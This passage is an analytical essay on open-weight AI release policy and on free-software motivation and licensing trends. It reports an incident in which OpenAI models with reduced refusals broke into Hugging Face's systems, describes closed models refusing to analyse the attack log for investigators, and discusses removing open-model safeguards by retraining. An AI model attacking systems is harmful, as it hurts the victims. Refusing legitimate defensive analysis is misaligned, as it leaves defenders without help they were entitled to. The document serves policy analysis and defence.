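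AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a similarly capable model without the safeguards. But if another developer is going to publish a similar model in half a year, a developer who holds back gains only half a year. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this objection in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), arguing that closed weights may gain time but don't change the long-term outcome. The value of that time depends on what people can do with it.

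### Why biology may be different

Half a year is useful in computer security because someone who finds a flaw in a program can write one fix and send it to every user, although many will be slow to install it. It is less useful against a new disease, since somebody has to develop a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and give it to millions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on this difference in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He worried that capable models might let attackers quickly turn viruses into weapons with easily obtained materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American covid vaccine programme. If open models in biology were also about half a year behind closed ones, that would leave far too little time to prepare.

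The evidence for his worry is thinner than the evidence on hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues compared reports from the US National Academies of Sciences and the research organisation RAND. Both reports concluded that AI systems could not yet create a biological threat by themselves and that an attacker still needed considerable expertise. They differed on urgency, partly because the Academies looked mainly at specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, while RAND looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. Both reports predate the models of 2026.

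An attacker also needs physical materials, so companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders. Governments can also stockpile medicines. These measures help whether or not anyone publishes weights, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little evidence of how well they would work against attacks that use AI. Tse and colleagues include such preparations in their risk thresholds, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable once society is better protected. But published weights reach every country at once, including the least prepared.

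### The Hugging Face investigation

The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. Closed models refused to analyse the log because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The security team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

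None of the attack data, including the credentials in it, left the company. Even if closed developers had exempted verified defenders from their filters, as has been suggested, Hugging Face would have had to send another company the credentials that the attacker had been collecting.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the incident by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company was more careful in its own disclosure, where it called the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job despite being months behind the best closed models, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the strongest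 models.

Mishcon de Reya draws a different lesson. The attack came from closed models at OpenAI, a leading laboratory, which had reduced the models' refusals for a test and took around ten days to identify the problem. This is a good argument against assuming that closed models are safe because their developers control them, but it gives little reason to think that publishing the weights would have been safer. Only OpenAI could run those models. If it had published the weights, anyone could have used them to attack Hugging Face deliberately.

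### Outside research and dispersed power

Published weights let researchers examine a model without the developer's permission, and AISI's Model Transparency team needs them for some of its work. Without the weights, testers can be limited by how the developer hosts the model. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, the hosting allowed them to run only some of their tests, so they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

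However, research on published weights comes too late to inform the decision to publish. If researchers find a flaw, the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it, whereas the operator of a closed service can fix the model for every customer at once. A closed developer can also give selected auditors full access before release, although it then chooses its own critics.

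The argument about power is harder to test. In July 2026 the best American models fully took over the target program in about 20 of the 41 tasks in that benchmark, while Kimi K3 did so in none. So open weights were then spreading the second-best abilities while a few companies kept the best. Open weights like these still protect customers from a supplier that cuts them off, but they offer much less protection against an owner of the strongest model who wants to misuse it.

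Neither side can say much about loss of control, the possibility that an AI system acts against everyone's wishes. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

### Marginal risk

The case against a particular release also depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. MINT Lab's *On the Marginal Risk of Open Foundation Models* introduces a framework for assessing this risk, and in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* found high-level agreement that it was the right measure. People who agree on the measure can still get very different answers, because they compare the new model with different things.

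As a made-up example, suppose that a determined beginner has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task with a new open model whose safeguards have been removed. The table compares this with what the beginner could do otherwise.

| Compared with | Chance of success | Apparent added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Books and web searches, no AI | 2% | 8 points |
| A closed model, as customers get it | 3% | 7 points |
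| The best open model already available | 8% | 2 points |
| A closed model with its safeguards switched off | 15% | −5 points |

The beginner can't normally use a closed model in the state shown in the last row. Comparing raw ability therefore understates the risk of publishing, because the service around the closed model provides part of its safety. In this example the beginner can already download the other open model, so stopping the new release would lower the chance of success by only 2 points.

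OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking. These versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger level. The comparison with o3 checked gpt-oss against a fixed limit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) separately considers marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from existing open models, by comparing gpt-oss with other open models. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-oss might slightly raise what open models could do. Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model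 Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

OpenAI was right to ask both questions, because comparing each release only with the previous ones has a serious flaw. In the example, suppose that every new open model may add 2 points to the best one available. After ten more releases the beginner's chance of success is

$$8\% + 10 \times 2\% = 28\%$$

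and every developer along the way could truthfully say that its own model had added very little. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this "a slippery slope" and object to it especially for open weights, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of the same effect and asks developers to state which baseline they use.

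Some companies' safety rules nonetheless let them relax their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges the danger of "risk creep" but points out that a fixed limit would put careful developers at a disadvantage if others ignored it. That is a reason to apply a fixed limit to all developers, which no single developer can do.

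### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers could publish stronger models if the safeguards were harder to remove, but in November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still described the methods for this as immature. Most of them are applied too late. A developer trains a model on all the data, including the dangerous parts, and then trains it not to discuss them. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and further training can make the model reveal it.

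O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried leaving knowledge of biological threats out of language models from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after checking each document against a list of terms common in writing about such threats. More than 90% of documents passed, and the strictest version dropped the rest. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let the harmless ones back in. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation required.

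The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. When the team then tried to teach them the missing material, the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues combined this with further training, every defence failed. They note that a person who can find the information may not need the model to read it. The models were also weak for their size, and the questions covered only harmless substitutes for the real knowledge. For a determined group, 10,000 steps of further training is not very many, though O'Brien and colleagues think it would have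 more trouble getting good training material. The research material they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by training a model against a subject while it was learning everything else. The test subject was medical knowledge. With a model of 1 billion weights, restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

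The choice of medicine as the blocked subject also shows a drawback such methods could have. A model that resists learning medicine will be hard to train for a hospital as well as for an attacker. On that subject it would be a little like the TiVo, since its owners would have a copy that they couldn't usefully change. A developer who cares about user freedom would want to block as narrow a subject as possible.

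Modular training might reduce this drawback by keeping sensitive knowledge in a separate part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the research company AE Studio with Anthropic. The method adds a small block to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, training changes mainly the virology blocks and sometimes leaves the rest untouched. A developer could delete those blocks before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved laboratories.

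They tried this on models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. In the main test, which covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, deleting a subject worked nearly as well as never training on it, and the deleted knowledge was hard to restore by retraining. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the deleted subject. But they still retained more knowledge of it than the smaller ones did, so a very large model might retain too much. Anthropic says in its summary of the work that it hasn't used the method in its products and isn't sure it ever will.

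Outsiders mostly can't tell how much filtering developers do. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the big companies could easily afford it but "are incredibly secretive". If developers published their training data, as the FSF demands, anyone could check what they had left in, which would serve safety as well as user freedom. Developers could still withhold what they had taken out, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

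### Amodei's statement

Amodei's statement was partly a reply to the open-weights letter. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open weights, and he described open models without dangerous abilities as "a public good". He also thought that a ban on Chinese models in American companies would fail on its own terms, because the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American companies. He asked for three other measures:

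- no sales of powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China, and action against smuggling
- action against industrial-scale distillation of closed models
- mandatory safety tests, before release, for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed

The first two measures mainly address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. He says this fear does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. Only the third measure is really about open weights.

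The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). Amodei wanted them to settle whether open models are riskier, rather than have anyone decide in advance. Test results can be ready before a release, whereas the letter's signatories would tie protections to demonstrated harms, which come later. Amodei admitted that testing would work only if it were global and included China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives some reason for hope, describing the risks of open weights as an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders.

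He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories' view that access helps defenders more in computer security, while his example from biology would support his view if it is right.

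### Anthropic's interest in the answer

Anthropic sells closed models, and cheap open ones limit what it can charge. Tech Brew's *An open and not-so-shut debate* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both lobbied privately for tighter restrictions. Such lobbying is compatible with Amodei's denial, since a restriction can fall well short of a ban, but it explains why people were suspicious. Critics, as Mishcon de Reya describes their charge, say Anthropic is using concerns about safety and China to justify rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and that these rules will quietly end open development.

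Amodei replies that the tests would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but doesn't want AI companies alone to set the thresholds.

The exemption doesn't help Moonshot or Z.ai, whose open models compete more directly with Anthropic's. Applying the same tests to every company might also affect open and closed developers differently. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer can cite filters and monitoring and perhaps still sell it. An open developer has far fewer protections to cite. The same rule could therefore block more open models than closed ones. A seller of closed models would want that, but so would someone who cared only about safety, provided that the closed developer's protections worked.

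Much of the argument can be judged without deciding which of these people Amodei is. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, whatever his motives. AISI, which sells no models, found that safeguards on open models barely hindered its tests. Biologists can assess the claim about biology. Mishcon de Reya's objection to Anthropic's argument about China doesn't depend on motives either. The firm accepts that controls on computing power are the only kind anyone could realistically enforce. But it notes that Anthropic sells models to the American government for defence, so Anthropic's complaint is that the wrong state might have such abilities. That may be good American policy, but the firm doesn't count it as a safety argument.

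Motives matter more when a decision requires judgment, such as where to set the threshold for testing or how much credit a closed developer gets for its filters. Anthropic shouldn't make those decisions, and neither should Nvidia, which profits when more people run open models.

### Tiered release

Amodei didn't specify what should happen to a model that does badly in the tests. Özcan and colleagues had suggested an answer a year earlier, in *Beyond the Binary*. Under their proposal, developers would open a model only as far as they could show that it was safe. Most models would stay free to download. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the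 weights. Government safety institutes would work out the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

Tse and colleagues have a similar scheme with three zones. Developers publish models in the green zone, restrict or delay those in the yellow zone and hold back those in the red zone. Their example of a careful release is GLM-5.3. Z.ai gave it first to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely as a service and finally published the weights. This delay gives defenders time to prepare, which may be enough to protect against hacking, but only a lasting restriction would help against a danger that takes years to prepare for.

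Restrictions are hard to maintain because every approved researcher who downloads the weights has a complete copy, and a single leak would make the release open. Keeping the weights in a sandbox avoids this, but then the developer again decides what researchers may do. Vetting also takes time that a defender may not have. The attacker moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and a small organisation in the same position would probably not have applied for access beforehand.

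A model in a restricted tier isn't free by the FSF's standard, because its recipients can't pass on copies or use it for any purpose they like. Özcan and colleagues would withhold those freedoms only for models that had not been shown to be safe. The FSF has not said whether any test result could justify withholding them.

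## Whether practical arguments weaken commitment

The FSF allows no exceptions to its four freedoms, partly because Stallman expects people who hear only practical reasons for free software to give it up when something else works better. If he is right, business arguments for openness win only temporary support.

Stallman's prediction combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people who came for the benefits leave sooner than people who came for the freedom. The second is that the words people hear decide which kind of supporter they become. A proper test would take a few thousand newcomers, introduce a random half to "free software" with talk of rights and the other half to "open source" with talk of quality, and count how many in each group switched when a better closed program appeared. If many more of the "open source" group switched, the result would strongly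 support the prediction. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The available evidence consists of surveys of developers, counts of licences, the histories of a few companies, and experiments on moral and practical language about other subjects.

### What developers say moves them

Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, surveyed developers on SourceForge, a website that hosted thousands of free software projects. They emailed people from a random sample of projects that already had code, and from all the mature projects with more than one developer. Between October 2001 and April 2002, 684 people from 287 projects answered, a response rate of 34.3%. Each could choose up to three reasons for contributing. These are some of the results:

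| Reason | All | Volunteers | Paid contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| To improve programming skills | 41.3% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Needs the software for work | 33.8% | 19.3% | 55.7% |
| Believes that source code should be open | 33.1% | 34.8% | 30.6% |
| Dislikes proprietary software and wants to defeat it | 11.3% | 11.5% | 11.1% |

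A third of developers chose the belief that code should be open as a reason for contributing, making it the fourth most common reason. Paid contributors chose it almost as often as volunteers, and the small difference could be due to chance. Being paid evidently didn't make developers abandon the belief, although companies may have hired people who already held it. The belief didn't predict how many hours people worked. Feeling creative was the best predictor, followed by being paid and liking the team.

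The survey is a poor test of Stallman's prediction because it reached only people whom a project still listed as developers, so it missed anyone who had gone back to closed software. Its wording also doesn't clearly separate ethical from practical support. Raymond could have ticked "source code should be open" as easily as Stallman, since someone who thinks open code has fewer faults will agree with it. The statement about defeating proprietary software is closer to the FSF's position, and only one developer in nine chose it.

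Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, put similar questions to 242 contributors in 2020, and 80% agreed that source code should be open. These respondents could agree with as many of 21 statements as they liked, and many had come to the survey through social media, so the 80% doesn't show that the belief had spread. Gerosa and colleagues therefore compared rankings. Among the questions that both surveys asked, the belief came fourth in Lakhani and Wolf's survey and tied for third in theirs. Their comparison with an older survey of more than 2,700 developers, described in Ghosh's *Understanding Free Software Developers*, gave the same result. So the belief hasn't fallen in the rankings after two decades of "open source", at least among people who kept contributing.

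Gerosa and colleagues also asked people why they had started and why they continued. The most common reason to start was needing the software, but of those who gave it, about a fifth now mentioned helping others and about as many mentioned learning. So people who come for a practical benefit can acquire other reasons. This partly supports Perens's plan to attract people with benefits and teach them about freedom later, but ideology isn't among the common new reasons that Gerosa and colleagues list. Overall, 28 people had started for ideological reasons and 19 gave such reasons for continuing.

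One result looks more favourable to Stallman. The odds of citing ideology as a reason to continue were 4.6 times as high among respondents with at least 15 years' experience as among novices. Ten of these 65 veterans said ideology was why they had started, compared with two of the 63 novices, so most of the difference was there from the beginning. People who join for freedom may last longer, or more people may have joined for freedom fifteen years earlier, when they heard more about it. Stallman would expect both, but counts of ten and two are too small to give either explanation much support.

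What contributors say about staying may also be unreliable. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, combined the results of 41 studies. Enjoyment, belonging and wanting to help had a correlation of 0.49 with people's intention to continue, but only 0.21 with the work they did (1 would be a perfect match). For pay, career and reputation, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. The contrast depends partly on a single dissertation with an unusually high correlation. If the contrast is real, people with unselfish motives overestimate how much they will do, so surveys overstate their commitment.

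Omidmand and Nosratabadi left ideology out because few studies report it and those that do define it differently. In *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024), for example, 53% of participants said that ideology was a strong reason for contributing, but some meant that software should be free and others meant doing social good. In *What Motivates Whom?*, Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked 208 practitioners about seven motives but not about ideology, and such omissions make it hard to detect any decline in ideological commitment.

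### Fewer new projects choose copyleft

The licences developers choose for their own code may be better evidence of their commitment than their survey answers. Copyleft requires that later users receive the four freedoms, while a permissive licence lets others distribute proprietary versions. If practical arguments weakened commitment, copyleft should have become less common relative to permissive licences.

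RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, reported that version 2 of the GPL fell from 46% of projects in January 2010 to 19% in January 2017, while the MIT licence rose from 8% to 29% and Apache 2.0 from 5% to 15%. The figures came from Black Duck, a company that checks software for licensing problems.

*The supposed decline of copyleft*, on anarc.at, describes a talk in which John Sullivan, then the FSF's executive director, attacked these figures. Black Duck sells its data on terms that forbid sharing it, so outsiders can't check the result in public. Sullivan had also found that the source of some of the data wrongly listed the GNU program Bash under a licence it had stopped using in 2011. A Black Duck employee conceded that the company's records might not suit the question, which requires a count of the new projects in each year. The FSF had also published version 3 of the GPL in 2007, so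 version 3 gained some of what version 2 lost. A reader who added the two versions together still found a clear decline.

A licence can also lose share while more and more projects use it. Since

$$\frac{46}{19} \approx 2.4$$

the number of projects under version 2 would have risen if the total number of projects had grown more than 2.4 times. Counts from Debian look something like this. Apache and MIT grew there, but the GPL didn't shrink in absolute terms. Debian has the opposite bias, though, because its developers probably like the GPL more than most programmers do.

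Later and larger studies show the same direction of change as Black Duck's data. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects*, examined 131 million public projects and found that 83% had no licence, so by default nobody else has permission to reuse their code. Among the rest, about 70% were permissive and 15% copyleft, and new projects had become less likely to choose copyleft over time. O'Grady (2026), in *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026*, estimates that permissive licences overtook copyleft between 2014 and 2017. In O'Grady's GitHub data, the permissive share peaked at 82% in 2022 and fell to 73% in 2025. That may be the start of a return to copyleft, but the recent samples are oddly small, and separate data on published software packages doesn't show the same fall.

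Projects that chose strong copyleft have mostly kept it. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that only about 8% later changed licence, compared with roughly a quarter of those under weaker forms of copyleft. They take this as a sign that people who choose a licence for ideological reasons stick to it, which is what Stallman would predict. Another possible explanation is that a project with many contributors usually needs permission from all of them to drop copyleft, and some can no longer be reached.

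Few developers record why they chose a licence. *License Usage and Changes*, a study of 16,221 Java projects by Vendome, Bavota and colleagues, found that commit messages about licence changes rarely gave a reason. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers found that developers often changed licences to make commercial reuse easier. This practical motive doesn't always mean that they care less about freedom. They may think, as Raymond did, that more users will have more freedom if companies aren't afraid of the code. Sullivan warned against "ascribing reason to numbers" and noted that some people choose the MIT licence because it is short, or because their lawyers told them to.

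### Companies that changed their licences

Stallman's prediction is about what happens when benefits change, as they did for several software companies. A company would publish a program under an open licence, attract users and sell services around it. Large cloud providers then began selling the same program as a service, in competition with the company. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counts about 18 projects that companies have moved since 2018 to licences that OSI doesn't accept as open source, and studies three of them in detail. In each of the three, other people started a fork, a separate version built from the last openly licensed code.

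| Program | Open licence and when it ended | Fork | Who worked on the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | Apache 2.0, February 2021 | OpenSearch | Mostly Amazon, whose regular contributors added 80% of new lines in the first year and 63% in the year to September 2024 |
| Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services | Mozilla Public License, August 2023 | OpenTofu | 31 regular contributors at 11 organisations, none of whom had worked on Terraform |
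| Redis, a database | BSD, a permissive licence, March 2024 | Valkey | 29 people at 10 companies, 18 of whom had worked on Redis |

The companies behind these programs, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, gave similar reasons, saying that others were making money from the software without sharing the work. Redis had promised in 2018 that the program would always stay under its BSD licence. Elastic called its announcement "Doubling Down on Open", although neither of the new licences met OSI's definition of open source.

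This fits Stallman's prediction well. The companies supported open licences while doing so was profitable and dropped them when they thought it no longer was. But this doesn't show that different arguments would have changed their decisions. HashiCorp's investors would have wanted a return even if the company had always talked about users' rights. Stallman might reply that a company that believed in those rights would have found another way to earn money. Perhaps it would, but these three cases include no such company to compare.

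The forks complicate his case, because practical people started them too. Amazon wanted to keep selling Elasticsearch to its customers. Twelve regular contributors from outside the company made 54% of the changes to Redis in the year before the new licence, and none of them contributed regularly in the six months afterwards. Many moved to Valkey with their employers' public support. The new terms would have hurt these companies, and the old licence gave them the right to continue with the existing code without the owner's consent. They didn't need to believe that closed software is wrong. Raymond was right that a licence protects everyone who has it, whatever their motives.

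That protection works only if somebody is willing to pay for it. Foster found five lasting forks, the three above and two more that came from the same licence changes by Elastic and HashiCorp. Users of most of the other relicensed programs had the same legal right to continue the old version, but no company like Amazon to do it for them. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported a manifesto against HashiCorp's change, yet employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote over half of OpenTofu's new code in its first year.

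Commercial interest can also bring a company back to open source. Elastic added the GNU Affero General Public License as an option in August 2024, and Redis has since done the same. An analysis by RedMonk that Foster cites found no evidence that leaving open source had improved companies' financial results. The Affero GPL, the stricter form of copyleft, requires a cloud provider that modifies the program to publish its changes, so a company worried about Amazon has a good commercial reason to choose it. The choice of licence is therefore poor evidence that Elastic or Redis believes in copyleft.

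### Experiments on moral and practical language

Unlike surveys and licence counts, experiments can separate the effect of words from the kind of people who use them, because researchers decide who reads what. However, none of the relevant experiments is about software, and they measure rather different things.

Raymond warned that moral talk puts executives off. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea in *The money or the morals?*, studying employees who try to interest their managers in a social issue, such as poverty or the environment. In a series of surveys and an experiment, moral language was more effective when it fitted the company's values, although employees tend to believe that economic language works best. The Center for Positive Organizations' *Fostering social change at work takes more than money* explains that managers who heard moral language expected to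 feel guilty if they did nothing. In slides on what appears to be earlier work in the same project, Mayer (2016) reported five studies in which the business case had no effect.

So Raymond may have been too quick to conclude that managers only respond to money. But most managers already agree that poverty is bad, whereas in 1998 few of them thought that a closed program wronged its users. Many sold closed programs themselves, so an appeal to users' freedom would have accused the company instead of fitting its values. Similarly, *When do moral arguments facilitate political influence* found in six studies that moral appeals on issues such as health care and military spending persuaded people when they matched the listener's own moral values. An advocate of free software might therefore do better to talk to a hospital about its duty to patients than about the four freedoms. However, these studies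 are about winning support, so they don't address Stallman's worry about keeping it.

*The business case for diversity backfires* (Georgeac and Rattan, 2023) examines a side effect of giving practical reasons. Companies can justify hiring a diverse workforce by saying that it improves performance or that it is fair. Just over 80% of Fortune 500 companies made the business case and 1% made the fairness case (Smith School of Business, *The problem with how we talk about diversity*). In five online experiments, LGBTQ professionals, women looking for jobs in science and technology, and Black students read statements by fictional companies (summarised in Carrier Management, 2022). On average, the business case made them expect to belong less and want the job less. They worried that the company would judge them and their work by their identity.

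The nearest equivalent in software is a volunteer whom a company welcomes because volunteers find faults cheaply. That volunteer may feel used, and may be quicker to leave when the terms change. The comparison is weaker for ordinary users, because an applicant reading a company's statement can rely only on its word, while a user of free software has a licence that the company can't revoke for copies it has already distributed. The finding about diversity also needs qualifying, since *Happy Talk* notes that talk of diversity's value has often had good effects on employees, such as less discrimination and more support for diversity programmes.

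Only one finding closely resembles Stallman's claim that people who support open source for purely practical reasons will leave. Glyphy's *Why the ‘business case’ for diversity isn’t working* reports that when a company's performance falls, people who believe the business case are more likely to think its diversity programme has failed and to support dropping it. But this is a blog's second-hand summary, and people who believe the business case may differ from others in ways unrelated to the arguments they heard.

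Moral language might also keep firms committed by making it embarrassing to leave. A firm that had called closed software wrong would probably look more hypocritical than HashiCorp did if it then closed its own, and it might hesitate for that reason even without a deep belief in users' rights. But an executive who foresaw the embarrassment might avoid making moral commitments, which would leave Stallman no better off.

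### What else changed after 1998

Even if words can change commitment, the name "open source" may not have caused the decline of copyleft. The dates don't fit very neatly, since version 2 of the GPL alone still accounted for 46% of projects in Black Duck's sample twelve years after the campaign for the new name began. The name could have had a slow effect, through a generation of programmers who learned only the practical reasons, but several other things also changed for people choosing a licence during those years.

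Package managers, the tools that download shared code for programmers, are the clearest example. The main one for JavaScript, npm, used to fill in a short permissive licence called ISC by default for each new package. O'Grady found ISC 31 times more common in data on published packages than on GitHub. Most of those developers probably just accepted the default. Licence choice also varies by programming language. Projects in C lean towards copyleft, while Go and Python projects lean towards permissive licences. Programmers in all three languages say "open source", so the term can't explain the differences between them, though it may have contributed to a decline they share.

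Cloud computing also weakened copyleft, because the ordinary GPL doesn't require a company to share its changes to a program it runs only on its own servers. A developer in 2015 therefore gained less from choosing the GPL than one in 1998, even if both cared equally about freedom.

Corporate hiring also matters, because employers often choose the licence for code their employees write. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies which sell services around a program tend to prefer copyleft, because it stops competitors from keeping improvements to themselves. Companies that sell products tend to want weaker terms, so that they can combine open and closed code. As more product companies paid for development, licences could have become more permissive without any individual programmer changing their mind. Raymond's campaign may have helped to bring those companies in. If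 so, the name affected licences by changing who paid for the software, whereas Stallman describes an effect on what people believed about freedom.

Spanish speakers might be a better comparison, since many of them learned the phrase "software libre", which can't mean that a program costs nothing. If they have kept using copyleft longer than English speakers who work in the same programming language for similar employers, that would be some evidence that the name has an effect.

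GitHub may also have accidentally run a small test of how wording affects the choice of licence. In 2013 it launched a website to help people choose a licence, and its figures show an unusual jump that year. Sullivan complained that the site's text favoured permissive licences, and GitHub reworded part of the front page in 2016. GitHub's licence report came out in 2015, so it can't show whether the new wording made any difference. Someone with later figures could compare the licences people chose just before and just after the change, when the cloud, package managers and employers were all much the same.

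## What model developers did when their interests changed

Stallman's prediction implies that a company that supports openness for its benefits should stop publishing weights when the benefits run out. This can be tested more quickly on AI companies than on programmers' licences. There are few such companies, they announce what they release, and their chief executives explain their decisions at length. Their commercial positions have also changed a great deal since 2024. But most of them changed several things at once, so the order of events is much easier to establish than the causes.

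### Meta's case in 2024

Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023. On 23 July 2024, when it published its largest Llama model up to then, Mark Zuckerberg explained why Meta released its models openly in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Most of his reasons were practical. He said that developers want to adapt a model with their own data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that Meta, after years of working under Apple's rules for phone apps, didn't want to build its products on a competitor's model. He also argued that open models would spread power more widely and would be safer because more people could examine them.

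The commercial argument for giving Llama away depended on Meta not selling access to its models. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta didn't, so releasing Llama did not cut into its revenue the way it would for a company that sold access.

Three months earlier the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would publish a model that cost $10 billion to develop. Zuckerberg said it would, as long as doing so helped Meta. He also said Meta would stop if a model became so capable that publishing it was irresponsible. By the middle of 2025 Meta had reason to consider both whether publishing its models still helped it and whether doing so was becoming too dangerous.

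### Closing the weights

In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg predicted "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. He did not describe the concerns. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, Nolan (2025) took the letter as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

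Meta was in commercial trouble at the time. Llama 4 had disappointed people that spring, and Zuckerberg had responded by starting a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hiring expensive researchers for it. He later admitted that Meta had been "off the trajectory that we needed to be on", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

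The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. Meta's shares rose 6% that day, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though investors may have been pleased with the model rather than the decision to keep its weights closed. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

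Meta's safety team concluded in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) that layers of safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", an assistant that Meta runs itself. A downloaded copy of the model would lack many of those layers, so the team could reasonably have reached a different conclusion about releasing the weights.

Meta had also started to sell access. In July it charged less than its competitors for Muse Spark 1.1, and Zuckerberg complained of their "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can cover its AI costs from advertising, which companies that depend on subscriptions can't do. Meta offered developers two prices for the next version, 1.2. The standard price is $1.25 per million input tokens, calculated from the discounts in DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. Developers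 who let Meta train future models on their prompts and the answers pay $0.10.

A developer who downloads the weights and runs them privately pays Meta nothing and sends it no prompts. The commercial argument of 2024 relied on a fact that was no longer true, and Meta's best models were closed, as Stallman would have predicted.

### Opening some of them again

Then Meta went back to publishing weights. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model of 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. This model has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

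Few people expected this. In July, Fast Company Middle East said that Muse Spark models were unlikely to have open weights "anytime soon", because they cost so much to develop and investors want a return. The forecast proved wrong within three months, which counts against the theory that a company closes its weights as soon as it has something to sell.

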